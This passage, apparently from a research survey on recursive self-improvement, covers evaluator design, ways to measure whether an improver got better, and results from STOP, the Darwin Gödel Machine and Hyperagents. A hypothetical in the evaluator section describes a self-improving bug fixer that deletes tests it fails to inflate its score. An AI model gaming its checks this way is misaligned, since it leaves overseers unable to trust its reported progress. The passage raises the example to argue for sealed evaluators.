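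The other argument is that improvement without enough self-reference will not last. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe that most systems that improve themselves soon stop gaining. They cite Self-Refine, in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers but levels off after a few iterations. They compare this plateau with von Neumann's critical size, below which automata can only build simpler automata, and propose a similar threshold for language models. Von Neumann concluded that a self-reproducing automaton needs two parts, the working machine and a tape that describes it.

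Zhang and colleagues call the ability needed to cross it *introspection*, meaning that a system can simulate its own operations and use the results to choose modifications. They build on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that for any computable operation on a program's text, some program carries out that operation on its own text. The instruction that prints itself is a simple case, in which the operation is printing. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that obtains its own code and simulates itself inside a virtual machine. They prove that such programs can make any modification to themselves and that, under a specific definition of equivalence, such programs are equivalent to the Gödel machine and share its optimality guarantee.

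Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to their own workings or the ability to change them. To modify itself completely, a model would need an adequate description of its parameters and of the mechanisms that run them, though not a literal copy of every weight. Zhang and colleagues name several possible obstacles, such as a model's incomplete access to itself and a limit on how many steps of computation it can carry out internally.

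Zhang and colleagues call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for complete autonomous self-improvement in their formal setting. The word "complete" matters because a system that can change everything about itself needs a description of everything about itself, while a bug fixer that improves its search procedure only needs a description of that procedure. The theorem also gives a program its own text, but not knowledge of which changes would help. Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine for every modification whether it would be an improvement.

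The evidence that systems stop gaining does not show that limited introspection is the cause, either. Zhang and colleagues say that even a system with a perfect model of itself would be affected by model collapse, in which models trained on the outputs of earlier models gradually lose variety. Language models also often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, so a weak evaluator could explain many of the plateaus. To test the threshold, researchers would have to give a system more access to its own workings, keep its evaluator and budget the same, and see whether it kept improving for longer. Researchers also have no agreed measure of a model's complexity, so nobody can yet say where the threshold would lie.

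### Should the system be able to change its evaluator?

If a system can rewrite everything except its tests, the tests may limit it. Once the bug fixer passes all of them, no further change can raise its score, and if the tests are wrong, it will keep getting better at the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues note that even the most sophisticated self-improving agents still depend on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria. They mention one exception, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators along with its agents, but in separate periods so that the standard does not shift constantly.

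Tan and colleagues take the opposite position for MetaRSI-v1. Their definition of a self-improvement operator allows changes to the policy that decides what to change, but requires whatever judges those changes to be fixed and outside the operator's reach. A language model diagnoses failures and proposes modifications. Ordinary code then rejects any proposal that goes beyond what the operator may edit, tests the rest in an isolated workspace, and scores them. The sealed evaluator from the previous section then scores the final system once.

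The bug fixer illustrates their argument. Suppose it passes 80 of its 100 tests. If it deletes 12 of the tests it fails, its pass rate rises from 80 to about 91 per cent, although it cannot fix any more bugs than before. Anyone who saw only the scores would record a large improvement.

This argument is about evidence, however. A system that could edit its own tests might really get better at improving itself, but outsiders couldn't tell from its scores. Tan and colleagues allow an evaluator to evolve if it only widens the range of what the system can check between sealed evaluations. The bug fixer could then write new tests to guide its daily work. Writing better tests would count as a meta-level change, since the tests determine which recipes it keeps, and the sealed evaluator would show whether those changes had helped.

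A system's own evaluator can also share its blind spots. When MetaRSI-v1 creates training questions in subjects without automatic tests, one copy of the model writes a question and an answer, and another solves the question without seeing that answer. The system discards the question if the copies still disagree after a limited number of revisions. Tan and colleagues point out that agreement does not guarantee correctness, since both copies may lack the same knowledge.

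Sunehag's criterion includes a fixed evaluator that always compares a successor with the system that produced it. A program outside the improvement process records which system that was, so the process cannot make its successor look better by comparing it with a weaker ancestor.

He also shows that a fixed evaluator need not have a highest score. For any system whose short runs can be listed completely, he constructs a single evaluator with an endless series of levels, each of which takes more work to reach than the last. The construction is artificial because it accepts only answers that the system could not produce within a set amount of work, and there is no reason to expect those answers to be useful. But practical evaluators can be open-ended too. For example, a rule that each version must beat the one before it sets no upper limit, unlike a suite of 500 tests.

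As a compromise, the Gödel machine may change its evaluator if the old evaluator approves. This stops the machine from adopting a bogus goal, but it also protects mistakes in the old evaluator. The robot from the first section had an evaluator that counted a reach as successful once the arm touched a spherical boundary. If that evaluator were the utility function of a Gödel machine, moving the target to the correct place would make the robot's present behaviour count as failure, so the machine would rate the correction as a loss and reject it. A sealed evaluator can contain the same mistake, but the people who wrote it can correct it without the machine's approval.

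## How can one tell that the improver got better?

The most direct test is to give the old and new improvers the same agent and the same budget, then compare the agents they produce. A system that cannot rewrite all of itself can still pass this test if it makes a lasting change to its improver that helps. A rise in the system's own score is weak evidence that its improver got better, because the agent usually changes along with the improver and either change could have raised the score.

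### Edited, retained and better

Niu and colleagues propose counting a retained change if it alters how the system produces its next improvement. This includes a new method of searching for recipes but not a new recipe.

Some changes inside the improver are harder to classify. Suppose the search drafts more recipes than it can test, so a small predictive model estimates how many old bugs each draft would fix, and the search tests only the most promising drafts. Every night the system refits this model to the day's results. The refitting affects which recipe the system finds next, but Zhou and colleagues would not count it as a meta-level change. They discuss robots that learn while they practise, where a fixed training procedure keeps refitting the networks that estimate future rewards or recognise success. Because the procedure stays the same, the refitting is part of running the existing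 mechanism. A meta-level change has to alter the mechanism itself, such as its objective, its update rule or its standard for selecting changes, and later rounds have to use the altered version.

This is a sensible default, because otherwise almost any learning system would count as changing its own improver. But after a year of refitting, the predictor may pick far better drafts than it did in its first week. Luo and colleagues allow for this by holding that an improver changes if a fixed training routine fine-tunes it on its own history of repairs, and that it can pass the first of their two tests for recursion. By contrast, an improver whose code changes in every round passes neither test if the changes come from a search that learns nothing from earlier rounds.

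Comparing versions of an improver is a better way to tell whether it got better than applying a rule about mechanisms. Testers can install the first week's predictor and the latest one in two copies of the same bug fixer, give both the same budget, and see which fixes more bugs. If the copy with the latest predictor fixes more, the improver got better, even though the routine that refits the predictor never changed.

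Being edited, being retained and being better are therefore separate conditions. The bug fixer's search for recipes can meet some of them without the others:

| What happens to the search | Did the system edit it? | Do later rounds use the change? | Does it find better recipes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system tries a better search on one bug, then returns to the old one | Yes | No | Yes |
| The system adopts a worse search after a lucky test | Yes | Yes | No |
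| Engineers install a better search | No | Yes | Yes |
| The system adopts a better search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row is recursive self-improvement.

Requiring retention rules out the first row, which *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* would class as local improvement, a change that lasts only for one episode. But where an episode ends is partly a choice. Luo and colleagues mention Zeva, a robot system whose memory carries over between retries of a task but not from one episode to the next. Zeva retains what it learns if a round is one retry, but not if a round is one episode. Anyone who claims that a system retains its changes therefore has to say what a round is.

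Zhou and colleagues also require the system itself to keep the change, based on evidence from its own experience. Later generations start from that change until another update replaces it. A search that the bug fixer used for three months before a better one replaced it still counts as kept, but a search that it saved to a file and never ran does not, because a kept change also has to be used. In Han and colleagues' example, a system revises its reward code, keeps the revision, and trains the next policy with it.

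### Cheaper or larger improvements

Sunehag counts work in steps of computation, which gives his condition of positive recursive gain an exact form. Write W(r, q) for the least work that system r needs to produce a successor that beats r by an amount q. A successor r₁ improves more cheaply than r₀, the system that helped to produce it, if

W(r₁, q) < W(r₀, q)

The improver also counts as better if it makes a larger gain than r₀ could with the same work. Both systems get the same limit on outside information, because a hint can replace a lot of work.

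Each system has to improve on its own score, because a fixed target would favor the system that starts closer to it. Suppose r₀ fixes 90 of 100 bugs and r₁ fixes 94. Reaching 95 takes r₁ less work because it has only one more bug to fix, while r₀ has five. If each system instead has to fix four more bugs than it already does, r₁'s higher starting score no longer helps it.

To check that r₀ helped to produce r₁, testers replace a part of r₀ and see whether the production of r₁ changes. Parts that r₁ only copies from r₀ do not count, so if engineers write a new search from scratch and carry over the old file of recipes, the old system has contributed nothing. The condition is still easy to meet. An old bug fixer that corrected one line of its successor's search code could pass, even if engineers wrote everything else. The test shows that the old system contributed, but not how much, which is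 one reason Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately.

The instruction counts of Sunehag's catalogue search, from the previous section, show how the measure works. He considers a round an improvement if the program can afterwards find two more words in at most 37 instructions each. Splitting a group of m entries takes 8m + 9 instructions.

| Round | Word to find | Sizes of the groups it splits | Instructions for splitting | Instructions in total |
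|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 16, 8, 4, 2 | 276 | 735 |
| 2 | 1000 | 8, 4, 2 | 139 | 598 |
| 3 | 1100 | 4, 2 | 66 | 525 |
| 4 | 1110 | 2 | 25 | 484 |

The other 459 instructions are the same in every round, and most of them write out the old and new states for the evaluator. The work of splitting roughly halves each round while the gain stays at two words, so recursive gain is positive in each of rounds 1 to 3.

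The example proves that the criterion can be met, but only under favourable conditions. Sunehag ordered the words so that each search starts splitting in a group that the previous search set aside. The later groups are also smaller, so it is hard to tell whether the program became a better improver or only had an easier job left.

Counting in steps also bounds the length of such a chain while the gain and the information limit stay fixed. Each reduction saves at least one step and every successful run takes at least one, so a chain that starts at w₀ steps can have at most w₀ − 1 successive reductions. For the catalogue the maximum is 734 reductions, and the program achieves three.

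For a real AI system the limit would be enormous, but it can matter sooner than it seems. If an improvement takes 10¹⁸ steps and each generation halves that number, only 59 halvings are possible. Recursive improvement therefore cannot go on indefinitely by making the same improvement in ever fewer steps.

Nobody can compute the least work for a system as complex as a language-model agent. A successful run shows only that the least work is no more than that run used. Improvers that propose changes at random also need different amounts of work from run to run, so Sunehag compares systems at a common reliability. In one of his examples, one system succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts and another on 40 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, the first needs 44 attempts and the second needs 10. The systems in his example produce answers, but the same arithmetic applies to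 improvers that produce changes.

### Ranking improvers by where they lead

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, ranks improvers by a fixed score instead of comparing each one with its successor. The system holds one program at a time from a finite set of programs that can generate one another. The current program generates another at random, according to its own fixed probabilities, and the system switches to the new program if it has a better score. There is no separate agent, because the programs only generate programs.

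The score is the average number of steps it would take to reach the best program from the present one, so lower is better. Wang works through a case with four programs, in which program 1 is the best:

| Present program | Chance of generating 1 | Chance of generating 2 | Chance of generating 3 | Chance of generating 4 | Average steps to program 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0 | 25% | 0 | 1.33 |
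| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 58% | 0 | 42% | 3.06 |

Program 4 can never generate program 1 directly, so it would look useless in a one-step test. But it scores only a little worse than program 3 because it often generates program 2, which usually generates program 1. An improver's value therefore includes the improvers it leads to.

Wang simulated this procedure with up to about a million programs. Each doubling of that number added roughly the same number of steps to the expected search, so search time grew only logarithmically. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, the system found the best program every time.

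The score's weakness is that computing it requires knowing which program is best and what every program would generate. Wang admits that this takes longer than checking all the programs one by one. The simulations therefore show that improvement can be very fast if someone can already tell which improver is better, but not how to tell. Sunehag's criterion doesn't require knowing the best program or what every program would generate, because it compares a system only with its own successor. However, testers have to run both systems and measure what they achieve. Wang suggests a similar method as a practical substitute for the score, judging each program by how well it does on design tasks that people can score.

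### Two comparisons that disagree

The result of such a test depends on which agent each improver starts from. Suppose each round gets 100 hours of computing, and the agent, a bug fixer, initially fixes 90 of 100 test bugs. In the first round, the old improver raises this to 94, and the system also revises its improver. In the second round, the new improver raises the score from 94 to 97. Testers then give the old improver a copy of the agent that scored 94 and another 100 hours, and it raises the score only to 95.

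| | Gain on the old agent (90) | Gain on the new agent (94) |
|---|---|---|
| Old improver | 4 | 1 |
| New improver | Not tested | 3 |

A *same-start comparison* gives the old and new improvers the same agent. On the new agent, the new improver adds 3 points and the old one adds 1, so the improver got better. An *own-start comparison* gives each improver the agent of its own generation. The old improver adds 4 points to the old agent and the new one adds 3 to the new agent, so by this comparison the recursion failed.

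Both results are correct. The old improver's gain fell from 4 to 1 because the remaining bugs were harder, as in the earlier example of ten rounds with rising difficulty. The better improver recovered 2 of the 3 lost points. Engineers deciding whether to keep a change to the improver need the same-start comparison, which shows whether the change helped. The own-start comparison shows whether the system's next improvement is as large as its last, which helps predict how far it will get.

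Sunehag's criterion is an own-start comparison, whereas Chen and colleagues recommend a same-start comparison, which they call a swap test. Zhou and colleagues describe their highest level in both ways. Their introduction requires each update to bring a larger gain than the previous one, but their formal definition requires a same-start comparison. The bug fixer fails the introduction's requirement but meets this part of the formal definition.

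The own-start comparison can also err in the other direction. Chen and colleagues describe two agents that both score zero, where any improver raises the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver works on the second, the later one seems better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. Matching the agents' starting scores does not remove the problem, because one agent can still be easier to improve than the other.

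Sunehag would count some of these cases as real recursive gain. A system that makes its own next step easier, as the catalogue search does by sorting its list, becomes more efficient at improving itself even though its code stays the same. This is a reasonable use of "recursive", but it applies to the whole system rather than to the improver.

The own-start result also depends on the scale. The old improver removed 4 of the old agent's 10 failures (40 per cent), and the new improver removed 3 of the new agent's 6 (50 per cent), so the new improver did better by share of failures removed but worse by number. Sunehag proposes that one fixed evaluator define which gains count as equal. The same-start comparison avoids this problem, because 97 beats 95 on any scale that ranks more repaired bugs higher.

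One limit of same-start comparisons is the untested cell in the table. If the new improver added only 2 points to the old agent, where the old improver added 4, it would be better from one starting point and worse from the other. This could happen if it were good at rare bugs but slow at common ones. Chen and colleagues therefore want testers to state whether a result holds for one starting agent or on average over a declared set of them.

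Testers must also be able to separate the improver from the agent. They can do this if the search for recipes is in its own file. If one language model does everything, they can still have the old and new systems each improve a copy of the same old agent. The catalogue search can't be separated this way, because the same index finds the words and reduces the work of the next round.

Many researchers instead run the process twice, once with the improver free to change and once with it frozen. In the example, the two runs would reach 97 and 95 after two rounds. From the third round on, the improvers would work on different agents, so later results would depend on both the quality of the improver and the state of the agent. The comparison therefore shows whether letting the improver change was worthwhile overall, but not whether the latest improver would beat the original on any particular agent.

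If a definition requires the improver to get better, the same-start comparison is the right test. Requiring a system to pass the own-start comparison would make the label depend on how fast the remaining problems get harder, as requiring acceleration would. Forecasting progress requires the own-start comparison as well. A system that passes the same-start comparison but fails the own-start one, like this bug fixer, is improving its improver but slowing down.

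### Other explanations for a gain

A new improver can get better results than an old one without being a better improver, most obviously because it had a larger budget. If the new improver ran for 150 hours and the old one for 100, and the new one scored 2 points higher, the extra 50 hours might explain the difference. Other resources need to match too. For example, the new improver may have more records of past failures to work from, and the old one might do equally well with the same records.

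Giving both improvers the same records shows whether the new procedure is better. Luo and colleagues also describe a control that measures the value of the records. They test the same improver without what it learned from earlier repairs and see how much worse it does. Their second test for recursion extends this control by having an improver revise itself once with its acquired knowledge and once without it. The revision made with the knowledge must beat both the other revision and the original improver, so a revision that changes nothing cannot pass.

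An improver can get better without the gain justifying the effort spent on it. Sunehag accounts for this by comparing complete plans over many future rounds. Suppose the bug fixer spends 150 hours developing a search that saves 20 hours a round and takes 5 hours a round to maintain. The net saving is 15 hours a round, so it takes ten rounds to recover the 150 hours. A same-start comparison on one round would correctly show that the new search is better, but would leave out the 150 hours.

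Easier tests can produce the same pattern as a better improver. Both improvers' agents therefore need to work on the same bugs, and neither system should have used those bugs to choose its changes. This is harder when the tests have to change, such as when the bug fixer moves to a new programming language. Zhou and colleagues suggest either retesting earlier generations on the new set or keeping part of the old set fixed for every comparison.

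A system that keeps its best-scoring changes also keeps the luckiest ones, so chance can raise its score more than one might expect. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when no proposal is any better than the starting system. If a loop tests 99 proposals and accepts each one that beats the current best score, it accepts about four on average and reports an average gain of about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the test scores (their typical random variation). If the bug fixer's score typically varies by 2 points from test to test, 99 worthless proposals would produce an apparent gain of about 5 points, which is more than the gain in either round of the example. The calculation assumes that the random errors are independent. They often aren't when a loop reuses the same bugs, so the result is a reference point rather than a prediction for a real loop.

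Fresh bugs remove this effect, because luck on the old bugs does not carry over. Testers also need to repeat the improvement itself. If an improver's final result varies by 2 points from run to run, the difference between two single runs typically varies by about 2.8 points, so a 2-point lead for the new improver would mean little. With 20 runs of each, the difference between the averages would vary by only about 0.6 points, and a 2-point lead would be convincing. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, only 20 of the 90 papers that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement tested the results of two or more runs of the full loop.

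A biased judge can inflate the measured gain even when the bugs are fresh and the experiment is repeated. Suppose a language model gives longer patches higher scores, and the bug fixer learns to write longer patches. Its score will rise on fresh bugs too if the same model scores them, and repeating the experiment will repeat the bias. Chen and colleagues show that the measured gain overstates the true gain by the growth in the bias multiplied by how strongly the final judge shares it. Switching to a different language model as judge may not help, since they cite a case in which judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers. Running the programs to see whether they work or fail is a more independent check, but only of the properties the tests cover.

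Few researchers have combined these precautions with a test of the improver. Chen and colleagues found that 23 of the 26 studies claiming a better improver reported a related comparison, and the new process did better in 22 of them. But only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Another 3 used identical starting points but did not state that the budgets matched. Two independent readings agreed only 72 per cent of the time on whether a study had a matched comparison, a partial one or none, so the counts could shift by a few.

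Three of the four strict comparisons favoured the later improver, and the fourth gave mixed results. In one, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the same released system, then improved one with the original improver of MetaRSI-v1 and the other with its revised version. With the same budget and sealed tests, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is direct evidence that the revised improver was better for that starting system, but it doesn't show how it would do from others. The audit did not count the Hyperagents transfer test as a same-start comparison because the test moved the agent to the new tasks along with its improver.

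## What have self-rewriting agents shown?

Self-rewriting agents have shown that a program built around an unchanging language model can edit its own improver, and that the edited improver can outperform the original when both start from the same agent. There is much less evidence that such gains repeat. Most of the measurements come from two related systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, and their developers ran the tests themselves.

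### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP; Zelikman et al., 2023) starts with a *seed improver*, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. STOP then applies that program to its own code. The language model stays frozen, so the system can change how it uses the model but not the model itself.

An improver does no task of its own, so STOP has to score it indirectly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the score comes from the solutions the improver generates. Suppose the seed improver raises the scores of three programs by 5, 8 and 2 points, an average of 5. A rewritten improver that raises the same programs by an average of 6 points would score higher. This scoring method comes close to building a same-start comparison into the system.

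STOP reaches rung 4 by design, because its improver rewrites itself. Zhang and colleagues object that STOP's score may not measure the right skill. For instance, an improver could be excellent at speeding up sorting programs but poor at rewriting improvers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. It starts with one coding agent, made of a frozen language model and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other can view a file or overwrite it entirely. The agent is also the improver, because the same program solves coding tasks and edits its own code.

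The DGM keeps an *archive* of working agents, which at first contains only the starting agent. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It then writes a request for one general improvement, in the form of a problem report that a software engineer could act on.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
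4. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

A child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The DGM picks parents at random but favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves only 20 per cent and has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the DGM picks it about half as often. Weak agents therefore keep a real chance, which turned out to matter. On the way to the best agent in one experiment, the score twice dropped below the parent's, at rounds 4 and 56, before a later agent on the same line beat all its predecessors.

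Many of the edits were ordinary engineering. The DGM changed the file tool to show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. It made the agent retry when a patch was empty or changed only test files. It also had the agent produce several solutions and use another model call to choose the best. A more precise file tool should help the agent edit other people's code and the DGM's own, so one edit can improve both the agent and the improver.

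The DGM can change only part of its improver. Each new version of the code-editing part edits the next version, as rung 4 requires. But the researchers wrote the instructions for step 2, and the DGM cannot edit them. Those instructions contain a fair amount of human expertise. They describe how the agent's code is organised, call for improvements that would work in any project, and forbid loops that might never end. Zhang and colleagues say that nothing in principle stops the agent from diagnosing itself, and they chose o1 instead because it reasoned better than other models available at the time. The language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents are also fixed.

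### Was the DGM's improver any better?

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and they used a subset that people had checked. Polyglot consists mostly of short programming tasks in several languages. They also ran three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
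| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system roughly matched a leading open-source agent that people had designed, which solved 51.0 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks.

The third row shows the version with a fixed improver, in which the agents still changed but the original agent made all the edits. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full DGM gained 30, which suggests that letting the improver change helped. Always editing the best agent reduced the gain by nearly as much, so the DGM's search method seems to have mattered about as much as its ability to edit its improver.

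A SWE-bench run of the full DGM cost about $22,000, and a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. That is about $730 per point gained for the full DGM and $530 for the fixed improver, although later points are usually harder to get. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stagnates, even if it costs more. They report that the fixed improver's gains tapered off quickly, so more money might not have helped it much, but a comparison at equal budgets would have settled the question.

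On Polyglot, the gap between 38 and 28 per cent is only five tasks. Three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score seems stable. Judging how reliable the gap is would also require repeated runs of the fixed improver.

The share of child agents that still worked is a more direct sign of a better improver. It was 51.3 per cent (41 of 80) in the full SWE-bench run and 32.5 per cent (26 of 80) with the fixed improver. An improver that breaks fewer children has more agents to choose from. But the two improvers edited different parents, some of which may have been easier to edit. The share was also 32.5 per cent in the version that kept only its latest agent, even though that version could edit its improver.

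Selecting agents by score exaggerated the DGM's gain on Polyglot. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored almost the same on both (14.0 and 14.2 per cent). The DGM had also worked from logs of failures on those 50 tasks, so some of the best agent's lead on them was probably luck or specialisation.

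Other tests measured how far the agent's gains carry over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model that the DGM had used, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. After similar swaps on Polyglot, the evolved agent led by only a little over 1 point. These results concern the agent, so they are evidence of a rung 2 improvement, but they do not show whether the evolved agent is better at improving agents.

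### Poets and programmers

The DGM scores the agent's coding but never scores its improver. The design relies on the assumption that a better coder will also be better at editing itself, which Zhang and colleagues call a key assumption. It is plausible for coding, since writing code and self-editing both require reading a program, finding what is wrong and changing it without breaking anything else. But the assumption covers only the editing, because the o1 step selects what to improve.

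*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, gives poetry as an example where the assumption fails. Suppose the DGM had to write sonnets, and an agent learned to keep the metre and avoid clichés. Its score would rise, so the DGM would pick it as a parent more often. But it would be no better at editing Python code, and its children would be no more likely to improve. An agent with a much better editing tool but dull sonnets would get few chances to use the tool.

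One response is to judge an agent by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor to the DGM called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. This resembles Wang's argument that an improver's value includes the improvers it leads to. Hyperagents keeps the score unchanged and makes more of the improver editable.

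### Agent and improver in one program

A *hyperagent* is a single Python program with two parts. The *task agent* (the agent, in this report's terms) does the task, and the *meta agent* (the improver) edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent can read the whole archive of earlier versions and their results, and it chooses what to change itself, so there is no equivalent of the DGM's o1 step.

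Zhang and colleagues started with a very simple program. The task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent receives an instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. It can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, the order of steps and the number of model calls. The language model, the tests, the task data, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed, though in a preliminary experiment they also let the system edit the rule for choosing parents.

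Hyperagents reaches rung 4 more fully than the DGM because its improver can also revise how it decides what to change. In one run, the improver wrote a performance tracker that compares the average score of the last five generations with that of the five before. It also began to keep notes. On the task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, it noted that generation 55 was right 63 per cent of the time but accepted only a quarter of the papers. Generation 64 was right 61 per cent of the time and more balanced, so the improver recommended combining the two. A later version accepted 94 per cent of papers and was right only 52 per cent of the time. The improver noted that it had overcorrected and wrote stricter rules for rejecting papers. Keeping and consulting such notes is a meta-level change because it affects how the system chooses its next edit.

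### Results on four kinds of task

Hyperagents worked on four kinds of task, and the last was held back to test whether a better improver would be useful on something new:

| Task | What the agent produces | How the test scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | Changes to a program | Share of programs that pass their tests |
| Paper review | "Accept" or "reject" for a research paper | Share that match the conference's decision |
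| Robot rewards | A reward formula for training a simulated four-legged robot | How well the trained robot does the task |
| Mathematics grading | A grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7 for a solution to an Olympiad-level problem | Share that match the experts' grades |

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians. In coding, Hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark, a gain of about 18 points. The DGM, which used instructions written specifically for coding, had gained about 17 points from a higher starting score.

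In runs of 100 rounds, the system worked on both reviewing papers and writing reward formulas for a robot. Agents practised by writing formulas that made the robot walk forward. In the test, they had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table gives median scores on tasks that were not available during the run.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
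|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The original DGM did badly, as expected from the poetry example, although its o1 instructions were also written for coding. It did much better after people rewrote those instructions for the new tasks. Hyperagents scored higher still, but its lead over the rewritten DGM was not statistically significant on either task. Agents from the rewritten DGM often wrote formulas that made the robot stand as tall as it could, as the human-designed formula does, while Hyperagents almost always produced a jumping robot.

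Hyperagents did significantly better than the version in which the original meta agent made every edit, so changing its improver clearly helped. That baseline was weak, though, because the starting agent scored zero on paper review for giving answers in the wrong format, and in most runs the original meta agent did not fix this within 100 rounds. The comparison therefore shows that the system can improve on a very simple improver. The rewritten DGM is a better baseline for comparing its improver with one that engineers have worked on, and the evidence from that comparison is inconclusive.

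Five runs is also a small sample. If the significance test paired the runs, its lowest possible exact one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, which requires all five pairs to favour the same method. A significant result is therefore possible, but one pair favouring the other method would put the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The archive seems to matter for improving the improver as well as the agent. Hyperagents chooses parents by the task agent's score, so a better meta agent gives no advantage until it has produced better children. Lu and colleagues found in their simulation that selection can favour such delayed benefits only if more than one lineage survives. The version of Hyperagents without an archive kept a single lineage and scored poorly on both tasks. This fits the simulation result, but the low scores may also be because a single lineage has trouble recovering from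 a bad edit.

### Moving the improver to a new task

A better test is to try the evolved improver on a task outside its original run. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from the paper review and robot runs to mathematics grading, which those runs had not included. They measured *improvement@50*, which is the test score of the best task agent a meta agent produces in 50 rounds minus the score of the task agent it started with. The meta agent cannot edit itself during these rounds, so the result depends on how good it already was at improving agents.

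They also needed to choose which hyperagent to move from each run. The highest scorer is not necessarily the best improver, so they chose the one whose descendants improved on it most on average, after weighting each descendant's gain by 0.6 for a child, 0.36 for a grandchild, and so on. Suppose one hyperagent scores 0.50, and its child, grandchild and great-grandchild score 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Its average weighted gain is about 0.052. Another scores 0.68, and its three children score 0.68, 0.66 and 0.69, for an average of about −0.002. The rule picks the first, although it has the lower score.

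A transferred hyperagent contains both an agent and an improver, and either could be responsible for a gain. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues transferred each part alone and reset the other to its original version:

| Part transferred | Improvement@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
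| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the improver. The rows for "neither" and "improver only" form a same-start comparison, since both begin with the original agent and allow 50 rounds. The worst run with an evolved improver beat the best run with the original improver by 0.42. This comparison also avoids the problem that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found with moving both parts.

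By contrast, the agents evolved by the DGM with rewritten instructions had a median improvement@50 of zero when moved to mathematics grading in the same way. The DGM's success on paper review and robot rewards seems to have depended on the instructions that people wrote for those tasks.

Some of the evolved improvers' 0.62 in Hyperagents came from fixing a simple fault that the original improver usually failed to fix. The original task agent scored zero on mathematics grading because its answers were again in the wrong format, so any improver that fixed the format would immediately gain a lot. A grader that Hyperagents later evolved for this task estimated that about 35 per cent of the solutions deserve full marks, so even an agent that always answered "7" might score about 0.35. The evolved improvers did considerably better than that. Starting both improvers from an agent that already answered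 in the right format would show how much better the evolved one is at the harder part of the job.

Paper review and mathematics grading are also similar tasks. Both involve reading a long text and returning a short verdict in a fixed format, so an improver that has learned to handle one starts with an advantage on the other. Each improver got the same number of rounds, but not necessarily the same amount of computation, since an evolved improver may do more in each round.

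Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger starting agent. They combined a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, and ran Hyperagents for 200 rounds with the improver free to change. Accuracy on the 100 test solutions rose from 0.670 to 0.700, or three more correct grades. On the full benchmark, which includes the solutions the agent had practised on, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These are useful gains on a good grader, but crediting them to the evolved improver would require a comparison run in which the original improver started with the same grader.

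### Do the gains repeat?

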